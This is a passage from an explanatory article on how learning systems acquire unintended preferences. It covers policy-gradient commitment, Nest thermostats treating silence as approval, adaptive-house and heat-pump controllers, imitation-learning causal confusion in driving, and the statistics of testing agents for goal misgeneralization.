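The learner starts with equal scores, so *p* is 0.50. If it happens to choose A, *z* rises to 1 and *p* to 0.73. If it chooses A again, *z* rises by another 0.54 and *p* reaches 0.82. The learner now strongly favours A, although B would have earned the same reward.

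The average expected update is zero throughout:

*p* × 2(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × 2*p* = 0

At *p* = 0.82, choosing A again adds only 0.35 to *z*, while choosing B would subtract 1.65 and bring *p* down to 0.47. The frequent small gains balance the rare large losses on average, but an individual learner can easily go a long time without a large loss. About a third of such learners choose the same action ten times in a row from the start, whereas a fair coin gives ten identical tosses only once in 512 attempts. Across many learners the preferences cancel out, since as many favour A as favour B.

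The accidental preference depends on the system treating every reward as a reason to repeat the choice. The usual correction is to subtract a *baseline*, a standard for what counts as a good reward, before updating the scores. With a baseline of 1, each choice has a net reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores never change and *p* stays at 0.50. Similarly, under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a fully predicted reward causes no further learning.

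In practice, the learner usually has to estimate the baseline. Suppose the baseline starts at 0 and then equals the average of past rewards. The first choice of A still raises *p* to 0.73. After that, the baseline is 1 and all further updates are zero, so the learner keeps its accidental preference for A.

### When does the accident last?

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call an update *committal* if it makes the learner more likely to repeat what it just did, however good or bad that was. A low baseline has this effect because most rewards exceed it. The learner's choices also determine what it experiences next, so a bad update can lead to worse data and then to more bad updates. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes that making updates less committal may be a more important function of baselines than reducing random variation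 in the updates, which is what researchers had mainly valued them for.

How firmly a learner commits also depends on the algorithm. In the two-action example, each further choice of A has a smaller effect because the update contains the factor 1 − *p*. The *natural policy gradient*, a variant designed to learn faster, lacks this factor. It raises the chosen action's score by the reward, minus any baseline, divided by the probability of choosing that action. Without a baseline, each further choice of A raises *z* by about 1 even when A is almost certain. The table gives the probability of A after an unbroken run of A, with a step size of 1.

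| Choices of A in a row | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Either, with a baseline of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99999 | 0.50 |

With the natural gradient and no baseline, about 82% of learners would repeat their first choice for ever. The method can also get stuck on a worse action. Chung and colleagues tested it on two actions that earned 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1, which effectively added 1 to every reward. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest, got stuck on the action that earned 0. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves the related general result that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if it commits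 slowly to the worse ones.

The ordinary policy gradient learns slowly enough that it can recover from an accidental preference. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses the update rule from the two-action example and proves that, with any constant step size, the learner ends up choosing the best action with probability 1. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result, under certain conditions, to learners that score actions by their features. So if an accidental preference reduces reward at all, enough further experience will erase it, at least in these simple settings.

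Undoing an accidental preference may take many more choices. Suppose an accident has left a learner choosing the better of two actions only 5% of the time, and that action earns 0.1 more than the other. If the learner followed the average update exactly, it would need roughly 125 more choices to return to even odds. With a difference of 0.01, it would need about 1,240. A game agent makes that many choices in minutes, but a thermostat that learns from a few corrections a day would need months or years. A learner whose training ends early keeps the preference.

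The convergence proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it does not establish where the two-action learner ends up. But the step showing that the learner never chooses a single action for ever does not use this assumption. The preference for A is therefore never final, though it can be very persistent. At *p* = 0.99 the learner tries B about once in 100 choices, and one try lowers *p* only to 0.93.

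### Biases without a difference in reward

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) modelled the training of more complicated learners and found similar effects when several answers to a question are equally correct. Under one common method, the average update leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, but random sampling makes them drift until one or a few dominate. Another method, which repeatedly retrains the model on its own correct answers, widens any initial lead one answer has over the others, even without sampling noise.

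This can happen even with a baseline, because wrong answers keep the average reward below 1. If a learner chooses equally often between two right answers and a wrong one, the average is 2/3, so each success is still 1/3 above the baseline. With a step size of 1, a single success makes that right answer 1.4 times as likely as the other. Larger batches reduce the drift because they are less likely to contain many more of one right answer than of the other.

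A baseline is also not enough when the learner's habits determine the reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies training in which a model samples several answers and the most common one is rewarded. With two possible answers and three samples, its formulas imply that subtracting the average reward removes only a third of the pull towards the model's current favourite.

A bias can also come from unequal experience. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue agents on a game in which two agents earned more from interacting if they had collected similar resources. Colour had no effect on reward, but agents spent more of their training with their own colour. When offered a red or a blue partner, they preferred their own colour. The bias faded with further training if the agents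 had any contact with the other colour. It was very strong when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact, so reducing it required rewarding contact and not just exposure.

*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) connects this result to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after one bad experience and so never finds out that it is usually fine. In both cases the learner has too little experience of the alternative to correct its bias. Govoni and colleagues consider it an open question when such early differences become permanent.

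### Accident or reliable cue?

A learner can develop an accidental preference for an action that is correlated with reward only by chance. In the two-action example, B earns as much as A, and if the same learner started again, it would be equally likely to end up favouring B. More ordinary experience can erase an accidental preference if the favoured action earns less than the alternative. More levels of the same kind could not have corrected the CoinRun agent, because its proxy was a reliable cue in those levels.

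Retraining with different random seeds can therefore help to distinguish preferences that arose by chance from those with a systematic cause. A preference that is the same in every run probably has a systematic cause, such as a reliable cue or a bias in the learner. Preferences that vary from run to run are harder to interpret, because chance can also affect which of several reliable cues a system learns to follow, as seems to have happened with the red and green colour channels in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes.

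## How do thermostats and other control systems learn the wrong thing?

A thermostat that learns from its users gets few corrections, and users make them to be comfortable, without thinking about what the device will learn. Each correction has to count for a lot, so the thermostat can easily treat a one-time change as a regular preference.

### What Nest users taught their thermostats

In Yang and Newman's study of the original Nest, ten of the 19 households gave interviews and kept a diary for three weeks. The man whose pregnant daughter came to stay was pleased with his thermostat in February 2012. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it because he couldn't train it to make different assumptions and felt he had "lost control over it".

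Residents also made misleading adjustments. Another man adjusted his new thermostat constantly in the first week "because it was fun to do", and it memorised a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased the schedule and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day. The Nest had no information about who had turned the dial. A professor set his schedule by hand because he thought his family often chose temperatures that were unnecessarily high or low, and he didn't want the device to learn from them.

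Of the 23 people interviewed, nine said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that the learning did not work well. Yang and Newman call the satisfied group "more than half", which is true only of the 17 people who gave one of these answers. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature, while people who adjusted the heating to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble. This makes sense for a device that matches temperatures to the clock, because in a household with a fixed routine, the time of day is a good proxy for what people want and rarely predicts the wrong temperature.

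These were opinions, not measurements of how well each schedule fitted its household. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households, and most participants were technically skilled, so other people might have found the device harder to manage.

Even these users struggled to work out what their thermostats had learned. One noticed that Auto-Away, which saves energy when the motion sensor has detected nobody for about two hours, had stopped switching on. In the first weeks it had come on while people were at home, and they had pressed the device to correct it. He suspected that they had taught it not to switch on by doing this too often. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was just badly placed to detect movement, which was probably the real cause.

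Yang and Newman's main proposal for preventing unwanted learning is *exception flagging*. The thermostat would still learn from ordinary adjustments, but users could mark any that it should ignore. The father could have turned the temperature down for his daughter and flagged the change. Yang and Newman think this would be technically simple, but point out that people may not recognise an exception when they make it. They might find it easier to recognise later, but it isn't clear when the device should ask.

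Under the proposal, the device would also still treat any unflagged adjustment as normal, so someone who forgot to flag a change made for a guest would end up with the same wrong schedule. Yang and Newman did not test the idea, and called for research on how to get people to label exceptions.

### Counting silence as approval

Nest redesigned its learning algorithm in 2014. According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the new version treated every interaction as information about the temperature a user wanted at that time on that day of the week. It treated a lack of interaction as a sign that the user was satisfied with the current temperature. It also used the room temperature and whether anyone was home.

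Treating an untouched setting as approval is attractive because people rarely correct a thermostat. The inference will often be right, but people also leave thermostats alone for other reasons. One of Yang and Newman's participants had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of raising the temperature. *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, describes a woman who forgot to turn her heating back up from 64°F to 70°F (about 18°C to 21°C) and realised only after her husband had come home and remarked on the cold two days in a row.

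Yang and colleagues also returned to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many users could not remember when they had last checked their schedules. When they looked during the interviews, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what the thermostat had been doing. They hadn't objected earlier because they hadn't been looking. Two of them found that it had been cooling an empty house over a weekend.

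Nest Labs tested the redesign in a six-week field trial in late summer. The company told all participants they were getting a new version but gave half of them the original algorithm.

| Measure | Original algorithm | Enhanced algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of temperature adjustments | 33.31 | 30.74 |
| Average number of schedule edits | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Said they preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
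| Said they preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |

These are the manufacturer's own figures, and the white paper does not give the number of participants. In the control group, 36% of people said they preferred the new algorithm even though they still had the old one, so only the ten-point difference between the groups can be due to the redesign.

Nest Labs interprets the 8% drop in adjustments and the 31% drop in schedule edits as evidence that the new schedules fitted people better. That may be true, but this interpretation relies on the same assumption as the algorithm, that people who leave the thermostat alone are satisfied. The survey is a more independent check, and its result was modest.

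Nest Labs recognised that a learned schedule can distort the corrections that follow. In early trials, people who started with a default schedule tended to over-adjust it and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if they had started with none. To estimate savings, the company therefore simulated both algorithms on records from people who had turned Auto-Schedule off soon after installation, because their dial turns were more likely to reflect what they wanted than to be reactions to the schedule.

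In the simulation, the enhanced algorithm saved 23.1% on cooling and 19.5% on heating, compared with holding the temperature near the top of each user's range. The original algorithm saved 17.0% and 13.9%. But the simulation replayed adjustments that people had already made, so it could not show how they would have responded to the new schedule.

### How a guest's temperature can outlast the visit

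What a thermostat learns can depend heavily on how it treats silence from its users. Suppose a thermostat is set to 21°C, and each day it moves its set point 30% of the way towards the temperature someone chooses. A guest chooses 18°C every day for four days.

| Day | Gap before the update | Set point after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20.10 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 19.47 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 19.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 18.72 |

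After *n* days the set point is 18 + 3 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>, so it moves more than three quarters of the way to the guest's preference in four days. If the residents then choose 21°C every day, the set point recovers at the same rate and passes 20°C on the third day.

But people seldom correct a thermostat until they are uncomfortable. If the residents tolerate any temperature within a degree of the one they want, they will stop after the third correction, when the set point is 20.2°C. The remaining 0.8°C of the guest's influence can then last indefinitely.

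Now suppose the thermostat treats a day without a correction as approval. After the guest leaves, each such day counts as a vote for 18.72°C, each correction counts as a vote for 21°C, and the set point is the average of the votes. The table compares this rule with one that ignores days without corrections and keeps the 30% step.

| Quiet days before the first correction | Corrections needed to reach 20°C if silence is ignored | Corrections needed if silence counts as approval |
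|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 30 | 3 | 39 |

If a thermostat treats a lack of adjustments as approval, each day that nobody changes a temperature set by a guest makes that setting harder to replace, even though the residents may have been away, busy or wearing sweaters. A more cautious rule would give less weight to a lack of adjustments, or count it only when people were at home and awake. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the residents liked the temperature or were only tolerating it.

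### What Google says about its thermostats now

Auto-Schedule, the learning feature on the Nest Thermostat E and the first three generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, works differently from the thermostat in the example. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* explains that Auto-Schedule only chooses temperatures that a person has set at least once, so it might adopt the guest's 18°C but would not drift to 18.7°C. It learns from every adjustment at first, but later only from patterns of adjustments.

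Once a Nest thermostat has settled on a schedule, how widely it applies two similar changes depends on which days someone makes them, according to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*.

| Days with similar changes | Days on which the schedule changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

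A guest who arrives on Friday and turns the heating down that evening and the next could therefore change the schedule for the whole week. Generalising across days is useful when someone starts getting up earlier for work, but it also applies the guest's changes to days when the guest was never there. One Nest user in Yang and colleagues' study found that the thermostat had copied a setting he made on a Wednesday to the other four weekdays.

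The fourth-generation model uses a different feature, Smart Schedule. Google lets users choose whether the thermostat applies changes automatically and notifies them, or suggests changes for them to accept or reject. They can also turn the feature off or erase the learned preferences. The suggestion mode is similar to exception flagging, but people review a proposed change to the schedule instead of labelling each adjustment. It should keep many temporary habits out of the schedule if people read the suggestions before accepting them.

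Google's help pages describe what these features do, but not how often they learn something the household didn't want. They also don't establish whether the current model still treats a lack of feedback as satisfaction, as Nest Labs said the 2014 algorithm did.

### A house that learned from complaints and energy bills

The computer scientist Michael Mozer had tried a more ambitious form of home learning in the 1990s, using a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado. As Mozer, in *The Neural Network House*, explains, the system controlled lighting, air heating, ventilation and hot water. It had to satisfy the inhabitants while using as little energy as possible. Copying the inhabitants' choices would have ignored the second aim, so Mozer expressed both discomfort and energy use in dollars and had the system minimise their long-run average sum:

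*J* = E[lim<sub>*κ*→∞</sub> (1/*κ*) Σ (*d*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *e*(*u*<sub>*t*</sub>))]

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the house at time *t*, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the system's decision, *d* is the cost of discomfort and *e* is the cost of energy. The sum runs over *κ* time steps. When an inhabitant overrode a decision, the system treated the override as a sign of discomfort.

The lighting controller learned by reinforcement. When someone first entered a room, it left the light off. If the person switched the light on, it chose the lowest brightness the next time, and it went higher on later visits if the person kept turning the light up. It found the lowest acceptable level within three or four visits. The controller also occasionally chose a dimmer light than the one it rated best, to test whether people would accept it. If nobody complained, it lowered its estimate of the dimmer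 setting's cost, and that setting could eventually become its preferred choice.

This system also treated silence as approval, but it was designed to find the least light that people would accept. *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, gives the prices it used: 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity and 1 cent for each light that someone adjusted by hand. Suppose that dimming a lamp saves 0.02 kilowatt-hours an evening, worth 0.144 cents. Dimming is then cheaper as long as the inhabitant turns the lamp back up on fewer than about one evening in seven. The system will therefore keep the light dim for someone who dislikes it every evening but turns it up on only one evening in ten.

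The heating controller learned when people would be at home and planned the furnace's operation accordingly. For an interval of *δ* minutes, it calculated the cost of discomfort as

*m* = *o* × *ρσ* × (*δ*/1440) × max(0, |*λ* − *h*| − *ε*)² / 25

where *o* is 1 if someone is at home and 0 otherwise, *h* is the indoor temperature, *λ* is the preferred temperature and *ε* is the deviation that people tolerate. The researchers based the price on lost productivity, with *σ* as an hourly wage and *ρ* as a number of hours. A full day at five degrees outside the tolerated range costs *ρ* hours' pay.

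In simulations that used eight months of occupancy data from the house, the controller's average daily cost was $6.77 when *ρ* was 1, compared with $7.49 to $8.12 for three simpler policies. When *ρ* was 3, its cost was $7.05, compared with $7.85 to $9.74 for the others. These results are evidence that the controller could exploit people's routines. Because the simulations assumed that the comfort formula was exactly right, they couldn't test whether the controller could learn people's tastes or whether a guest could teach it the wrong temperature.

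Mozer and colleagues list "mutual adaptation" as one of their lessons, and the term also describes what happened with the Nest. One of Yang and Newman's participants made fewer adjustments because he had decided that the thermostat merely memorised them. Another walked past his thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. Once people start managing a learning device like this, their actions are no longer straightforward evidence of what they want from it.

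### A learning heat-pump controller in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two advanced heating controllers in the same occupied house in Indiana. The *model predictive control* system used a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours, carried out the first step and planned again. Engineers built and tuned its model by hand. The reinforcement-learning controller planned in a similar way, but learned its model and the weights in its objective. It began by imitating a month of records from the existing controller and then updated itself every night.

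| Measure | Existing control | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | n/a | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved after allowing for indoor temperature | n/a | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Estimated share of people who would be dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

The reinforcement-learning controller saved slightly more energy overall, but partly by keeping the house cooler. On one cold day, for example, it held the house at 19°C although the users had asked for 20°C. The comparison is also imprecise, because the two advanced controllers ran in different winters, each with 23 usable days, and the 95% interval for the reinforcement-learning controller's total savings was 14% to 30%.

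The controller did learn one useful preference that nobody had written into its objective. The house had a heat pump and a much less efficient electric backup heater, and the learned objective came to penalise the backup much more heavily. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this both to early imitation of the old controller, which had seldom used the backup, and to later reward. An incidental feature of the training data can therefore be helpful, but if the old controller had overused the backup, imitation could have taught the opposite preference.

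The occupants used a survey to report discomfort three times in 30 days. The first report came on the second day, while the controller was still adjusting its objective. During the other two, the set point and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, as the user had requested for that time of day. A controller that relied only on the schedule would have detected no error, while one that responded to every complaint might have changed a schedule that was usually right.

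The controller's model of the house also went wrong. In simplified form, the model was

*C* d*T*/d*t* = (*T*<sub>m</sub> − *T*)/*R*<sub>m</sub> + (*T*<sub>out</sub> − *T*)/*R*<sub>out</sub> + *Q* + *A* *I*

where *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*<sub>m</sub> is the temperature of the building's heavy materials, *T*<sub>out</sub> is the outdoor temperature, *Q* is the heat supplied and *I* is the strength of the sunlight. *C*, *R*<sub>m</sub>, *R*<sub>out</sub> and *A* are numbers that the controller had to learn. During the trial, its estimate of *A* became negative, which implies that sunshine cools a house.

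Mulayim and colleagues mainly blame their data, which lacked variety because they had not deliberately varied the heating to see how the house responded. The controller also chose a level of power but could apply it only by changing the thermostat's set point, and the thermostat used a different temperature sensor. The researchers suspect that the false solar estimate made the controller less efficient, but say only a controlled experiment could confirm this.

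Communication failures created a further risk. If a command never reaches the thermostat, the controller still records it as carried out, along with a temperature change it didn't cause. Learning from such records can corrupt the model. The researchers recommend reading the set point back from the thermostat before using the data, which would be a simple safeguard.

### Why steady control can hide the truth

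The following small example shows how a controller can fit its data perfectly and still have a dangerously wrong model. Let *x* be a system's deviation from where it should be, and let *u* be the controller's action. The system follows

*x*<sub>next</sub> = *a* *x* + *b* *u*

where *a* determines what the deviation does if left alone and *b* is the effect of the action. The controller doesn't know *a* or *b* and has to estimate them from data. Throughout the period of data collection, it uses the rule *u* = −0.7*x*. Substituting this into the equation gives

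*x*<sub>next</sub> = (*a* − 0.7*b*) *x*

The data therefore determine only *a* − 0.7*b*. Suppose that the true values are *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, which make this quantity 0.5. The false values *a* = 0.57 and *b* = 0.1 also make it 0.5. Both pairs predict that the deviation will halve at every step, which is exactly what happens, and no amount of data collected under the same rule can distinguish them. (Rewards can leave a learner's goal undetermined in a similar way.)

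The difference matters when someone uses the estimates to design a new controller. A designer who believes the false pair and wants to remove the whole deviation in one step would choose *u* = −5.7*x*, because 0.57 − 0.1 × 5.7 = 0. In the true system, the multiplier is 1.2 − 5.7 = −4.5, so a deviation of 1 becomes −4.5, then 20.25, then about −91.

| Control rule | Next deviation under the false pair | Next deviation on the true system |
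|---|---|---|
| *u* = −0.7*x* | 0.5*x* | 0.5*x* |
| *u* = 0 | 0.57*x* | 1.2*x* |
| *u* = −5.7*x* | 0 | −4.5*x* |

The false pair also makes it look safe to switch the controller off, when the deviation would actually grow by 20% at every step. A less aggressive new controller can also fail. With a rule of the form *u* = −*kx*, the true system is stable only if *k* is between 0.2 and 2.2. A controller designed from the false pair to shrink the deviation to less than 35% of its size in one step would have a *k* above 2.2.

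Random disturbances to the system do not solve the problem if the action still follows *x* exactly. They produce more values of *x*, but *u* is always −0.7 times as large. What the learner needs is variation in the action that the state doesn't determine. If the controller adds a known test signal *d*, so that *u* = −0.7*x* + *d*, the equation becomes

*x*<sub>next</sub> = (*a* − 0.7*b*) *x* + *b* *d*

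If *x* is 1 and *d* is 0.1, the true pair predicts 0.6 and the false pair predicts 0.51, so one noiseless measurement is enough to distinguish them. With noisy measurements, the controller needs a larger signal or more repetitions. Briefly using another rule, such as *u* = −0.9*x*, would also distinguish them, because the true pair then predicts 0.3*x* and the false pair predicts 0.48*x*.

Control engineers call data with enough continuing variation *persistently exciting*. To define this for the example, write each observation as a vector *φ*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>). The data are persistently exciting if there are a number of steps *N* and a constant *α* > 0 such that, for every starting time *s* and every vector *v* of length 1,

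Σ<sub>*t*=*s*</sub><sup>*s*+*N*−1</sup> (*v* · *φ*<sub>*t*</sub>)² ≥ *α*

This means every stretch of *N* steps must include some variation in every direction. The original rule fails this test because it keeps 0.7*x* + *u* at zero, which leaves no variation in the direction (0.7, 1). The false pair differs from the true one in exactly that direction, by 0.63 in *a* and 0.9 in *b*.

Excitation, which here means varying the heating to learn about the house, can make the occupants uncomfortable. In the Indiana trial, the engineers fitted the predictive controller's model to data that included periods of lower temperature, but the reinforcement-learning controller's training data had no such variation. Mulayim and colleagues add that excitation conflicts with imitation, because a controller can't learn to copy ordinary operation faithfully from a period when someone was deliberately disturbing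 it.

The controller with the false pair has the right goal, bringing *x* to zero, but a wrong model of the world. It would succeed with the correct values of *a* and *b*. The CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, so a better model of the game would only help it reach the wrong place. A thermostat can have either problem. One that has learned a guest's preferred temperature has the wrong target, while one that has learned that sunshine cools the house may have the right target and still heat the house badly.

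### Learning to drive from recorded driving

Driving systems that learn by imitation can make a related mistake about which features of a scene call for an action. One of the first was ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a vehicle from camera images. In a 1989 paper, Pomerleau reported that the network's internal units learned to detect whole roads when all the training roads had the same width, but individual road edges when the width varied.

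*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 *Nature* article by Davide Castelvecchi, recounts the best-known story about ALVINN. In 1991, the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Tests of the network's responses suggested that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. This account appeared 25 years after the event, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment reported at the time, but it fits what Pomerleau had reported about the influence of training roads.

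Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes two other effects of unvaried driving. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the network gets no examples of how to recover after drifting to one side. Pomerleau created these examples by shifting each camera image to imitate a vehicle in the wrong position and correcting the steering direction to match. A long straight stretch near the end of training can also make the network forget how to take curves, so he kept a varied store of earlier examples.

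In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine use an imagined car to explain a subtler problem. The car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver could predict braking very well from the light alone, even when the driver is braking for a pedestrian. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view would have to learn from the road, and could drive better despite having less information.

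De Haan and colleagues recreated the problem illustrated by the brake light in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the learner observed. Imitators with this extra information performed worse when they had to act for themselves. The researchers proposed training a policy that could work with many different subsets of the observed features, then using either an expert's answers or trial runs to find which subset led to good behaviour. Recordings of the expert alone would not have been enough to find it, because the misleading feature predicted the expert's actions so well.

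Later work found similar behaviour in more realistic settings. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) described an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. A car that is stationary at one moment in a recording is usually still stationary at the next, so a network can learn not to accelerate at low speed. The car then stops at a red light and has trouble starting again. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues tried to prevent imitators from simply repeating the previous action by removing information about that action from the network's learned representation.

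Researchers disagree about whether the choice of features is the cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the problem is a shift away from the training distribution. The learner's own decisions affect what it observes next, so small errors lead it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. On this view, a designer should focus on collecting data from the situations the learner creates rather than on identifying the true causes of the expert's actions. On either explanation, a low error on recorded driving is poor evidence of how the system will drive.

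## How can an unintended preference be detected?

Developers usually test an agent on new situations generated the same way as its training situations. For CoinRun, these would be new levels with the coin still at the right-hand end, so an agent that seeks the end scores as well as one that seeks the coin.

A few separating cases in the training distribution may not be enough to reveal an unintended preference. Suppose the coin is away from its usual position in one level in 1,000. A test of 500 levels has a 61% chance of containing no such level (0.999<sup>500</sup> = 0.61). In a much larger test, an agent that missed the coin in every separating case would still succeed in 99.9% of levels, and its failures would look like ordinary errors. Blüml and colleagues similarly criticise Atari research for usually training and testing agents in identical games, which hides the agents' reliance on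 shortcuts.

A developer can get round this by testing the agent in situations that training did not include, or by examining the policy itself.

### Building a separating test

A tester begins by listing the proxies that the agent might have learned, which include any feature that regularly accompanied success. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the proxies included a direction, a location, a colour and an intermediate step (collecting keys). The researchers expect learners to favour proxies that are simpler to detect or more frequent than the intended goal. For a thermostat, the list might include the hour, the day of the week and the presence of a particular person.

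Each proxy then needs a test where following it leads to a different outcome from pursuing the intended goal, and preferably from following the other proxies. The table shows where three possible CoinRun agents would end up in two kinds of test level.

| What the agent pursues | Coin halfway, solid end wall | Coin halfway, end wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | At the coin | At the coin |
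| The end wall | At the wall | At the wall |
| Movement to the right | At the wall | Beyond the wall |

Only the level with the permeable wall distinguishes all three agents.

A change to the game can also alter more than the tester intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, reversing a CoinRun level would put the coin on the left, so that moving right no longer leads to it. But the agent has had little practice at running left past obstacles, so it might fail only because it lacks that skill.

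To reduce this problem, Blüml and colleagues mostly made their Atari games easier. They checked whether the altered games were easier by having people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play the altered version for 15. People scored much higher on the altered version in 11 of 15 games and somewhat higher in two more. They did slightly worse in one game and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. Even the pixel-based agent that coped best with the changes lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

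The tester next records what the agent chooses, including when it chooses nothing. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object separately from those in which it reached one. The results also need a baseline, because an agent can touch an object by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a CoinRun agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin slightly less often, so the coin may have weakly influenced them.

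Even when the goal object is placed at random, some situations do not separate the intended preference from an unintended one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner. In many random mazes, the way to the corner passes the cheese, or the cheese is already in that region. When they removed these mazes from a sample of 10,000, 5,239 remained in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

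Finally, the tester checks that the agent's skills are intact. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured the agent's performance on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and how well it achieved the proxy goal on levels where they differ. An agent that does well on both measures but earns little true reward when the goals differ is probably pursuing the proxy. Detours provide a further check that it is not just repeating a habit.

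Success at the proxy can be difficult to measure. In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy seems to be something like "collect too many keys", which is hard to express as a goal. The researchers instead recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying. The separating levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

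### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an agent follows a proxy in 5% of separating cases and pursues the intended goal in the rest. The chance that a single test reveals nothing is 0.95, so the chance that *n* independent tests all reveal nothing is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A tester therefore needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the agent follow the proxy at least once. More generally, if the agent follows the proxy with probability *p*, the number of tests needed for a probability *c* of seeing it at least once is the smallest whole number that satisfies

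*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| How often the agent follows the proxy in separating cases | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures count only separating cases. If the tester uses ordinary situations and only 1% of them are separating cases, the agent will visibly follow the proxy in 0.05% of all the situations tested. The tester would then need 5,990 situations instead of 59.

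The tests also have to be independent. If the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, running it 59 times on one level is only one test, and running it on 59 levels that differ only in their background is not much better.

If an agent never follows the proxy in 59 tests, the tester can be fairly confident that it does so in less than 5% of similar cases, but cannot conclude that it never does. A single failure proves only that the agent can miss the goal. To show that it has a stable preference, the tester needs enough failures to estimate their rate and compare it with the rate expected by accident.

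The failure rate also depends on which separating cases the tester chooses. Mini and colleagues' agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the fork, and the path length from the cheese to the fork. The straight-line distance to the fork mattered even after they controlled for path length, although it doesn't affect how far the agent has to travel. The agent seems to have been drawn to cheese that was close to it in the image. A tester who always put the cheese near the fork would have seen few failures and might have passed the agent.

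These calculations apply to one trained agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one capable agent with a strong, unusual preference among 512 agents that differed only in their random seeds. If the true frequency is one in 512, a developer would have to train and test about 1,530 agents to have a 95% chance of finding one like it.

Testers will miss a proxy they haven't listed, however many tests they run, unless a test happens to separate it from the intended goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent seeks yellow objects, and the coin is the only yellow object in the game. A tester could put the coin in random places in a million levels, and the agent would fetch it every time, just as it would if it were seeking coins. Varying each constant feature of the training environment in turn would help, but testers would still have to think of the features, and they could easily overlook one like a colour channel.

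### Policies that people can read

Reading the policy can reveal a proxy that nobody listed. For example, anyone who opens a thermostat's schedule can see that it will hold the house at 18°C every Friday night. This only works if people look, and many Nest users rarely checked their schedules.

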